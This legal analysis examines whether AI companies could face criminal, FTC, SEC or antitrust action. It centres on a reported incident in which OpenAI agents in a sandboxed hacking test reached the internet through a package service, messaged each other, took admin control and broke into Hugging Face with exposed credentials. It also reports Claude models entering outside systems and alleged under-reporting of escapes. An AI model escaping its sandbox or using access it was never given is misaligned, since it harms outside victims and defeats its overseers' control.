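Trump put "CRIMINAL" before "REGULATORY" in his September post, and at the United Nations he named the Justice Department as the body that would watch AI. Federal criminal law applies to AI companies. If an employee lied to federal officials or hacked a competitor for the company's benefit, prosecutors could charge both the employee and the company. They would find it much harder to bring a case over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. During the attack, OpenAI's AI agents did things that would almost certainly be crimes if a person had done them, but there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI asked for the attack.

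### How a company commits a crime

A company has no mind of its own, so federal courts hold it guilty of a crime if an employee commits the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. They developed this rule from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. Senior managers need not have approved the crime, and a company policy against it is not a complete defence.

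A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can therefore be convicted because of one junior engineer's crime. But the engineer must have had the state of mind (mens rea) that the offence requires. This is usually intention or knowledge, but some offences need only recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. Negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, is rarely enough for a serious federal crime.

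In a large company, the relevant knowledge may be spread among employees who never shared it with each other. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a jury could add together what different employees knew. Courts are much more reluctant to infer from that combined knowledge an intention that no single employee had.

To convict an executive of a company's crime, prosecutors normally have to show that the executive ordered it, helped with it or agreed to it. Under a few stricter public health and safety statutes, a senior person can be convicted for failing to prevent a violation they had the authority to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a food warehouse even though he had left the cleaning to others. Congress has not created a similar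 duty for the heads of AI companies, so prosecuting one over a runaway agent would require evidence of what that person knew and did.

### Why an AI agent is not an employee in law

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents would make them read like an indictment that included a confession. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) reports his remarks and the views of several lawyers who disagree about what the government could charge.

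Ohm's comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but the most important difference is that an employee can form a criminal intention, which the law then attributes to the employer. American criminal law does not recognise an AI system as a person who can do that, even if the software industry calls it an "agent". A prosecutor therefore has to find a human whose own acts, such as designing the test or letting it continue, meet the definition of a crime.

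The result seems unfair, because a company may avoid responsibility for a task by giving it to software rather than a person. That is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but a weaker argument in a criminal court, where judges traditionally resolve real doubt about a statute's meaning in the defendant's favour.

### What OpenAI's staff had seen before the attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which gave them 898 real software flaws and asked them to turn each one into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems, but could fetch software packages through a shared internal service. OpenAI has published a technical report with a detailed chronology:

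- In late May, agents in earlier training runs used the package service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some forbidden internet access at around that time.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.
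- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it had identified and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents began to reach the internet through a different flaw, which was previously unknown. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while looking for material that would help them solve their tasks.
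- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. It connected this with Hugging Face the next day.

In its civil lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). California also alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly reported 27 incidents.

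The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. A civil lawsuit can allege both, but the difference could decide a criminal case. Someone who ignores a warning has seen it and may be reckless or worse, while someone who misses it is at most negligent. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to each other when they made the early July fixes. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. To test that account, prosecutors would need internal messages and alert records showing who read each warning and what they decided to do.

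### The attack under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Four of its offences come closest to what happened at Hugging Face:

| Offence | What the defendant must do | Result that prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or beyond it | The defendant obtains information |
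| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the sending of a program, code or command | The defendant intentionally causes damage |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | The defendant recklessly causes damage |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Damage and financial loss, whatever the defendant expected |

Prosecutors could easily prove that someone or something got into Hugging Face's computers, because server logs and OpenAI's own report show agents running commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the server processes that handle datasets for its users. They would have more difficulty showing that a human "accesses" a computer when an AI agent breaks into it, but an old case suggests that this is possible. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer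 to another. It spread through university, government and military networks without further instructions from him, and in *United States v. Morris* (1991) an appeals court upheld his conviction under the CFAA. A defendant therefore can't escape the law just because a program broke into the computers.

Authorisation is also fairly straightforward. Anyone may read Hugging Face's public pages, including the agents. But the agents then got into private systems by exploiting flaws and using other people's login credentials, which they had found exposed on the internet. Carelessly publishing a password does not give others permission to use the account. Hugging Face could settle most of this element by testifying about who was allowed to do what.

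The prosecution would have the most trouble proving intent. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told CyberScoop, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today." Under the department's policy, prosecutors must be prepared to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. The policy is in the department's manual for its own lawyers, so the attorney general could relax it without asking Congress, but only Congress can remove the word "intentionally" from the statute.

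*Morris* weakens the prosecution's case here. The appeals court held that the government had to prove Morris intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. Morris designed his worm to get into other people's computers, but misjudged how fast it would spread. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to attack practice targets inside the company's test environment and, on the known facts, did not want or expect the agents to enter Hugging Face.

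*AI Gone Rogue*, a briefing by the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), is more optimistic about a prosecution. It cites *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case in which a carmaker's remote software update accidentally damaged a customer's vehicle. The judge thought the customer had alleged enough intent for the claim to continue. However, Porsche had meant to send its update to the car. Both cases show that someone who intentionally accesses a computer can be liable for damage they did not intend, but not that the law treats access as intentional when a program escapes from a closed test.

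The lawyers' strongest point concerns recklessness. OpenAI tasked highly capable models with exploiting software flaws, turned off safeguards and left a link to outside networks that earlier agents had misused. A jury might well call this reckless. But § 1030(a)(5)(B) covers reckless damage only when the access was intentional, so prosecutors could prove that OpenAI ran its tests recklessly and still lose.

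The prosecution would again have a stronger case on damage, which the CFAA defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. The agents copied four private code repositories, but that alone may not count as damage because the originals were unharmed. Running unauthorised code on production systems and changing a private repository probably would. The more serious version of the reckless-damage offence also requires a further harm, such as $5,000 in losses over a year, and Hugging Face's bills for investigating and repairing the intrusion would probably meet that threshold. Section 1030(a)(2) requires no damage, but the agents' success in obtaining information would not help the prosecution if nobody at OpenAI intended the access.

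### When would OpenAI's staff have known enough?

If someone at OpenAI had watched the agents enter Hugging Face on 11 July and chosen to extend the test, prosecutors could argue that this person knowingly used the agents to continue an unauthorised intrusion. OpenAI's account gives no sign of this, since the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer and only later found that its own agents were responsible. Chat messages and the test system's controls would be the best evidence for either side.

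Courts sometimes also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, if the defendant believed a fact was very likely and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who suspected an escape and switched off the logs might meet that test, but poor logging alone would not be enough.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued more broadly to CyberScoop that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it did not know this might happen, and that after several incidents, a further incident would be "at a minimum knowing". His argument is persuasive about recklessness but less so about intent, because a developer can know that escapes sometimes happen without knowing that a particular test will end in a break-in. The argument gets stronger as escapes become more frequent. If a company knew that nearly every test of a certain kind ended with agents attacking outsiders and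 kept running such tests, a jury could reasonably infer that it had accepted those attacks as part of the work.

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had entered the production systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Cohen and colleagues report that a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old records, which suggests that its staff did not know about them when they happened. That would make a criminal case over those tests even more difficult than the one against OpenAI, but the same mistake in a later test would be much harder to excuse.

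This reasoning could harm safety by discouraging disclosure, because every candid incident report makes it easier to prove what a developer knew before the next incident. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment and the reasons for each decision to reduce safeguards, since a good record can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. That advice encourages care, but a company with a bad record might write down or publish as little as possible.

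### A user who orders a break-in

Prosecutors have a much simpler case if a user deliberately tells an AI agent to hack someone. Suppose a man instructs an agent to get into his former employer's payroll system and copy everyone's salary. He intends to access the system, knows he has no permission, and obtains information. It makes little difference that the agent chose the method, because federal law punishes a person who willfully causes someone or something else to carry out a criminal act (18 U.S.C. § 2). His prompts may even be better evidence of intent than prosecutors get in an ordinary hacking case.

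His guilt would not automatically make the agent's developer guilty. Aiding a crime generally requires intending to help it succeed, and selling a general-purpose service that criminals misuse is usually not enough. A developer that learned what he was doing and knowingly helped him get around its safeguards would face a much greater risk of criminal liability.

The case is harder if the man asks the agent to find a public salary survey and the agent breaks into a company's server to get it. He then has the same defence as OpenAI, because he wanted a result that the agent could have reached lawfully and did not know that it would commit a crime to do so.

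The June 2026 executive order is aimed mainly at people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes. Section 4 directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA and other criminal laws against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. It specifically mentions "employing AI agents" to take data unlawfully for a later criminal purpose. Rubin, Gass and colleagues, writing for the law firm Latham & Watkins, note that the order concerns existing statutes, so it did not widen any crime or remove the requirement of intent. Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that companies may face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier, although the order may make charges more likely.

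### The Medicare breach and victims abroad

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

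The CFAA's definition of a "protected computer" includes one outside the United States if its use affects American commerce or communications. An American prosecutor could argue that a portal connected to the internet meets this test, although the link to the United States is less obvious for an Australian health agency than for Hugging Face, which has customers worldwide. The prosecutor would still need to prove intentional access, and minor effects would make it harder to prove damage.

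A foreign victim also adds practical problems. The server logs and many of the witnesses are in Australia, so American prosecutors would need its government's help. Prosecutors might also give the case low priority because the people whose data was at risk were not Americans. Some evidence could have disappeared during the long delay in telling Australia, before anyone there knew to preserve it.

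Australia could investigate under its own federal Criminal Code. The Code suits the problem better in one way, because it lets prosecutors prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. But the law must still be able to attribute the physical act to the company, so the status of an AI agent would still be a problem. Australia would also need American cooperation to obtain documents or people from California. If an agent attacked a dozen countries at once, each government might hold only part of the evidence and have no defendant it could easily prosecute.

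### Lies, cover-ups and weapons

Some criminal laws apply more readily to AI companies than hacking laws do, because they depend on what people say or do rather than on what a model does.

**False statements.** Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, it is a crime to knowingly and wilfully tell the federal government a significant lie about a matter within its jurisdiction, even when not under oath. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. The law applies even to the voluntary testing arrangements. A developer may refuse to show a model to the National Security Agency, but an employee who takes part and invents reassuring test results commits a crime. An honest mistake, or an optimistic forecast that the employee believes, is not a crime under this law.

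**Obstruction.** Executives often get into more trouble for hiding an incident than for causing it. In 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after hackers stole the company's data. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be a manager deleting records of an escape to mislead investigators, which can bring up to 20 years in prison under 18 U.S.C. § 1519. But companies have no general federal duty to report every cyber incident, and they may lawfully dispute a subpoena in court.

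**Fraud.** Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343) covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception through electronic communications, and normally carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental testing took place under strict control and constant oversight. To prove fraud based on that assurance, a federal prosecutor would have to show that someone knew it was false and meant to use it to get money from customers or investors.

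**Biological weapons.** Under 18 U.S.C. § 175, anyone who knowingly develops a biological agent for use as a weapon can be imprisoned for life. 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent crime. A terrorist who used a chatbot to design a pathogen could be prosecuted under these laws. The chatbot's developer could be prosecuted only if someone there knew about a particular plan and helped anyway. Carelessly releasing a model after weak biological safety tests would not be enough.

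State law is tougher on carelessness if somebody dies. The California utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. A state prosecutor might bring the same charge against a developer whose gross carelessness killed people, but would have to prove that the company's conduct caused the deaths. The states hold this power, not Trump, and they could use it only after a disaster. The Hugging Face case would not be much easier to prosecute under California's computer-crime law, because its offences also require knowing conduct.

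### What a conviction could change

A judge can normally fine a company up to $500,000 for each federal felony, or up to twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. Even the larger fine might not worry a frontier developer, but a convicted company could also lose government contracts. A judge can put the company on probation for up to five years and require it to improve its compliance programme. Prosecutors can also negotiate a settlement that places the company under an independent monitor.

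A monitor with access to a developer's training runs would somewhat resemble the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September. But the government would first need a credible criminal case, and the monitor would cover only that company for a limited time. If prosecutors threatened a weak case to get a monitor, the company might fight it in court.

Executives have more to fear than their companies, because they can go to prison. The general time limit for federal charges is five years, so prosecutors could still bring a case over the July attack in the first half of 2031, under a different president. So even executives who are confident that Trump's Justice Department won't prosecute them have some reason to remain careful.

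### Lina Khan and the penny candy case

Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, made a similar claim on 13 September 2026, the day before Trump's posts. She wrote that law enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives for creating and releasing dangerous, unvetted or defective products, and that there was "no AI exemption" from existing laws. According to *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026), she did not mention the Hugging Face attack.

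Khan supported her argument with a 1934 U.S. Supreme Court precedent, *Federal Trade Commission v. R. F. Keppel & Bro., Inc.* Keppel made cheap candy that shops sold to children by a kind of lottery. In one assortment of 120 penny pieces, four had a cent hidden in the wrapper, so a child who picked one of those got the candy free. The FTC found that this encouraged gambling and took business from rivals who refused on moral grounds to sell such packages. Some rivals had reluctantly copied the method to avoid losing customers.

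The Court upheld the FTC's order to stop. It reasoned that a business competes unfairly if it forces rivals to choose between losing trade and adopting a practice they feel a strong moral duty to avoid, "even though it is not criminal". Many AI researchers describe their industry in similar terms. If one company cuts safety testing to release a model sooner, its competitors may feel they have to do the same.

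However, *Keppel* is not a precedent for prosecution. It was a civil case about an FTC order, no one was criminally charged, and no individual executive was on trial. The Court expressly said that the practice did not have to be a crime for the FTC to prohibit it. Khan quoted the case accurately. The confusion comes partly from the word "charge", which the FTC commonly uses for its civil complaints, and partly from Wright's headline, which refers to prosecuting chief executives. Khan's post is easier to defend as a claim about civil law, but read that way, it does not show that the government has the criminal power Trump described.

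The case has limits even in its own field. The Court stressed that Keppel was exploiting children and that the law had long condemned gambling, and added that the FTC has no general power of "censoring the morals of business men". An AI company could argue that developing a risky model quickly is unlike an old and widely condemned vice. Khan's supporters could answer that the Court deliberately left room for the law to cover new practices.

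Khan's claim about dangerous products has better support in a 2023 case, in which a jury convicted two executives of Gree USA, an appliance company, of failing to report that its dehumidifiers could catch fire. The statute they violated requires companies to tell a federal agency about dangerous consumer products. It is doubtful whether that statute covers an AI model, and no federal law makes it a crime simply to release one without vetting it. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it was not a consumer product in any ordinary sense.

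Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, gives a stronger reply to those who think a prosecution is hopeless. In an interview with Marcus in *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?* (2026), she argues that investigators don't wait until they have all the evidence, just as they don't after a car crash. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a crime took place. Outsiders cannot see the messages that would show whether anyone at OpenAI had the necessary intent, but a grand jury can demand them.

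By 4 October, Khan herself was calling on Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

### Investigations so far

There are no reports of criminal charges against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Lawyers and officials interviewed for CyberScoop's 2 October article were still discussing a federal charge as a hypothetical. Criminal investigators often work in secret, so an investigation could be under way without having been announced.

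State officials have been more visible. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported in June, before the attack, that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection. After the attack, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had broken the state's consumer-protection laws, according to *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala). That is a separate question from whether anyone committed a computer crime.

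Delaware's Department of Justice has also served an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). The department handles both civil and criminal matters, so the subpoena alone does not show that Delaware is considering criminal charges. The department had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business a year earlier.

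Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September and called the company's decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Recklessness is a legal standard in some crimes, but a senator's use of the word has no legal effect. Congress can demand information and refer a matter to the Justice Department, but it cannot prosecute anyone. A private lawsuit seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, on the grounds that the company is responsible for their conduct. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

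The most important government case is a civil suit that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November under the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged conduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two OpenAI entities he sued. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which helps show that OpenAI should have prevented it but is far from enough to show that anyone intended it.

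OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's earlier subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents. If the case goes ahead, California's lawyers can ask the court to make the company hand over internal documents. Messages from May to July could show whether staff missed the warnings or understood them and carried on. Prosecutors might be able to use that evidence in a criminal case even if it was obtained through a civil one.

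## What could consumer-protection, securities and competition agencies do?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI avoids the main problem with a prosecution, because the state can win without proving that anyone intended the attack on Hugging Face. Some federal agencies have civil powers with the same advantage. The FTC acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acts against companies that mislead investors. These powers do not depend on exports or military contracts, so they apply even to a purely American developer. The FTC and the Justice Department also enforce competition law, but enforcing it could make the companies less safe if it stops them from agreeing to slow down.

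### When is an unsafe AI product unfair or deceptive?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, 15 U.S.C. § 45, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in nearly every industry. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

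Suppose a company sells an AI agent that can read its customers' email and make purchases for them. In testing, the agent sometimes finds passwords in old messages and uses them to get into other people's accounts, but the company releases it anyway. Stolen money would be a substantial injury, and small losses count if enough people suffer them. The owners of the other accounts could not have avoided the harm, since they never chose to use the agent. The company would probably argue that the agent's benefits outweigh the thefts. That argument would be weak if a cheap limit on the agent's access would have prevented the thefts, and stronger if the only fix would have made the agent useless.

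Courts have accepted comparable claims about older technology. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC sue a hotel company over weak computer security, even though outside hackers had stolen the guests' payment details. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), another court held a website responsible for fraud by users who printed cheques on accounts they did not own. The FTC's closest AI case concerned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial-recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. In 2023 the FTC alleged that using the system without reasonable safeguards was unfair. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on that claim.

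The unfairness test is harder to apply to the disasters that worry Amodei, because an injury that has not happened yet must be "likely". In 2016 a federal appeals court suspended an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, partly because the judges doubted that "likely" could include low-probability harms. On that reading, the FTC could lose a case about a model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even though most people would consider that risk far too high. The commission could reasonably reply that its policy has long treated a significant risk of concrete harm as enough. But it would also have to prove the 5% figure, and experts disagree widely about such numbers.

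Deception is usually easier to prove. The FTC has to show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone. If a developer advertises that independent experts tested its agent and they did not, the FTC has a simple case. A vaguer claim, such as "safety is our priority", would be much harder to disprove.

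OpenAI's alleged assurance that it tested experimental models under strict control falls somewhere in between. The FTC could compare the assurance with records of what staff did. Unlike a fraud prosecutor, it would not have to show that anyone knew the assurance was false. OpenAI might answer that customers do not choose ChatGPT based on how the company tests unreleased models.

This law could also make the White House Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", partly enforceable. If a company tells customers that it follows the accord's controls and then ignores them, the FTC could sue over the false claim. But a company can avoid this risk by promising less, because a developer that says nothing about safety may be harder to sue for deception than one that makes ambitious commitments and falls short.

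### What the FTC can order, and when it can fine

The FTC can demand evidence before it accuses anyone. A civil investigative demand works like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony about a suspected violation. Under section 6(b) of its statute, the commission can also order companies to file special reports for a general study, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. Under Lina Khan, it used this power in January 2024 to examine five companies' AI investments and partnerships with cloud providers, according to Andrews in *With AI, FTC vows not to repeat privacy mistakes*.

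The FTC can ask a federal judge for an injunction under 15 U.S.C. § 53(b) if a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. This is its best tool for stopping a release before it happens. The judge would consider whether the FTC was likely to win the case and whether an injunction would serve the public interest. But no law requires developers to tell the FTC about a planned release.

Most cases end in a consent order, a settlement that commonly binds the company for 20 years. In data-security cases, the FTC has often required regular checks by an outside assessor. It could ask an AI developer for similar checks, a modest version of the embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal. But a company that thinks it would win in court has little reason to agree.

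The FTC has made companies delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models trained on users' photos, because the company had allegedly misled those users about how it used the technology. The FTC also made Rite Aid delete models built with its shoppers' images. Both orders dealt with the misuse of people's data. Ordering a company to delete a frontier model that it had trained lawfully but that turned out to be dangerous would go well beyond those cases. Deletion also would not recover copies that people had already downloaded or stolen.

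The commission's biggest weakness is that it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It can in some cases, such as when the company broke a specific FTC rule or knew that the commission had already condemned the same practice in a litigated case. Violating an existing order is much more expensive. Facebook paid no fine when it settled a privacy case in 2012, but paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking that settlement. The Supreme Court also ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the commission cannot use § 53(b) to get money back for consumers, so it has to use a slower procedure. A frontier developer may therefore fear the investigation and publicity more than the penalty.

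### The FTC's AI cases since 2025

Most of the FTC's AI cases have been about exaggerated advertising. In 2025 it finalised a settlement with DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human one. It also took action against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was 53% accurate on general text. The FTC (2026) announced in August that Cox Media Group and two other firms would pay $930,000 in total over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". These cases show that the FTC can check a technical claim against evidence, but none involved a frontier model's safeguards.

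In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission came closer to addressing safety when it sent section 6(b) orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The orders asked how the companies tested chatbots that act as companions for harm to children and teenagers.

In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. In 2024 the FTC had alleged that this feature gave users the means to deceive shoppers, and Rytr agreed to stop offering it. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that a general tool should not be illegal just because someone might use it for fraud. Trump later made him chairman, and the administration told the FTC in its 2025 AI plan to review past orders that burdened innovation. In setting aside the Rytr order, the commission found that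 the original complaint had not shown a violation.

Ferguson's objection has some merit, because almost any writing software can produce a fake review. But a frontier developer could quote his objection if the FTC blamed the company for a criminal's use of its model. The commission would have to argue that its case was different because the developer knew of actual harm or had ignored specific warnings.

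Despite this, Ferguson has opened the most important federal consumer-protection investigation of frontier developers so far. On 30 September 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over safety risks (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. On 14 October, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. A person familiar with the investigation told Curi that the FTC also planned to make top executives testify.

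The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, in which it would compare what the companies told customers with what happened. Such a case would avoid the difficult question of how safe a frontier model has to be. No FTC complaint against either company over these incidents had been reported by early December.

In October the Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced an industry-wide "mandate" to report and fix incidents immediately. The task force probably cannot enforce it, but the FTC might be able to act against a company that publicly promised to comply and then did not.

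States have moved faster in some ways. On the day of the FTC's demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. Florida's attorney general had already asked a court for a temporary injunction against the company over inadequate safety measures. Unlike the federal statute, state consumer-protection laws often allow fines for a first violation and sometimes let individuals sue.

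### What must AI companies tell investors?

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the SEC that describes the material risks to its business, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. Under that approach, even a small chance that a company's product causes a catastrophe would be worth disclosing.

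Anthropic and OpenAI both submitted confidential drafts of their IPO filings in June 2026. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October and listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November. OpenAI has moved its share sale to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. Until then, OpenAI has fewer duties to publish information, but it is raising money privately, and the federal ban on securities fraud applies to private sales too.

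Anthropic's IPO filing was unusually blunt about risks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that models were getting better at circumventing oversight. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information.

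The law gives companies strong reasons to be this candid. The SEC can suspend an offering if the registration statement is materially misleading, and investors can sue over it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A company can also be sued for describing a past event as a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its data when the company allegedly knew that they already had. Anthropic was therefore prudent to describe the break-ins as past events.

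As a result, the public learned details that no federal safety law required Anthropic to publish. But the SEC does not decide whether a business is too dangerous to run, so once Anthropic had described the risks accurately, the agency could not make it test a model longer or delay a release. Despite the disclosed risks, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion and its shares rose on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

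The investors may have believed the warnings. Shareholders normally cannot lose more than they paid for their shares, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. An investor who expects a small chance of disaster and a large chance of enormous profits can rationally buy the shares, even if the bet is terrible for everyone else.

Disclosure rules also have gaps after a company goes public. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring public companies to report material cybersecurity incidents within four business days of deciding that they are material. The rule covers incidents that threaten the company's own systems and information. If a company's AI agent breaks into someone else's servers but the company's own systems are unharmed, the company may not have to report the attack under this rule, though it might have to disclose it elsewhere if the cost were large enough.

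### Can rival companies agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department can bring civil cases, or criminal ones against serious cartels. The FTC can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output to raise them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to train more capable models for six months, customers would lose the improvements that competition might have brought. A court might liken this to a limit on output and condemn it automatically, or it might apply the rule of reason because the agreement was new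 and had a safety purpose.

Even under the rule of reason, a safety purpose might not protect the companies from liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act. The ruling is a serious obstacle for AI companies because Amodei's case for pacing depends partly on the claim that a race makes development unsafe.

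The government has challenged an agreement to slow innovation before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development and installation of pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. The carmakers were allegedly holding back a technology that would have made their products safer, whereas AI companies would be delaying capabilities they considered dangerous. Despite this important difference, the case shows that competition law protects rivalry over new technology as well as prices.

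On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that the companies agreed to a slowdown when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

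The plaintiffs' main problem is proving an agreement. Executives who praise a proposal on the same day have not necessarily committed their companies to carrying it out, and *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) requires more than similar behaviour by rivals. Private messages showing that the companies agreed on a schedule would make the case much stronger. The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers lost something, which is difficult if the alleged deal didn't delay any releases.

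There are several lawful ways to slow down or cooperate on safety:

- A company can slow down on its own. The plaintiffs accept this. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after poor results in safety tests, and that would be legal if it made the decision independently.
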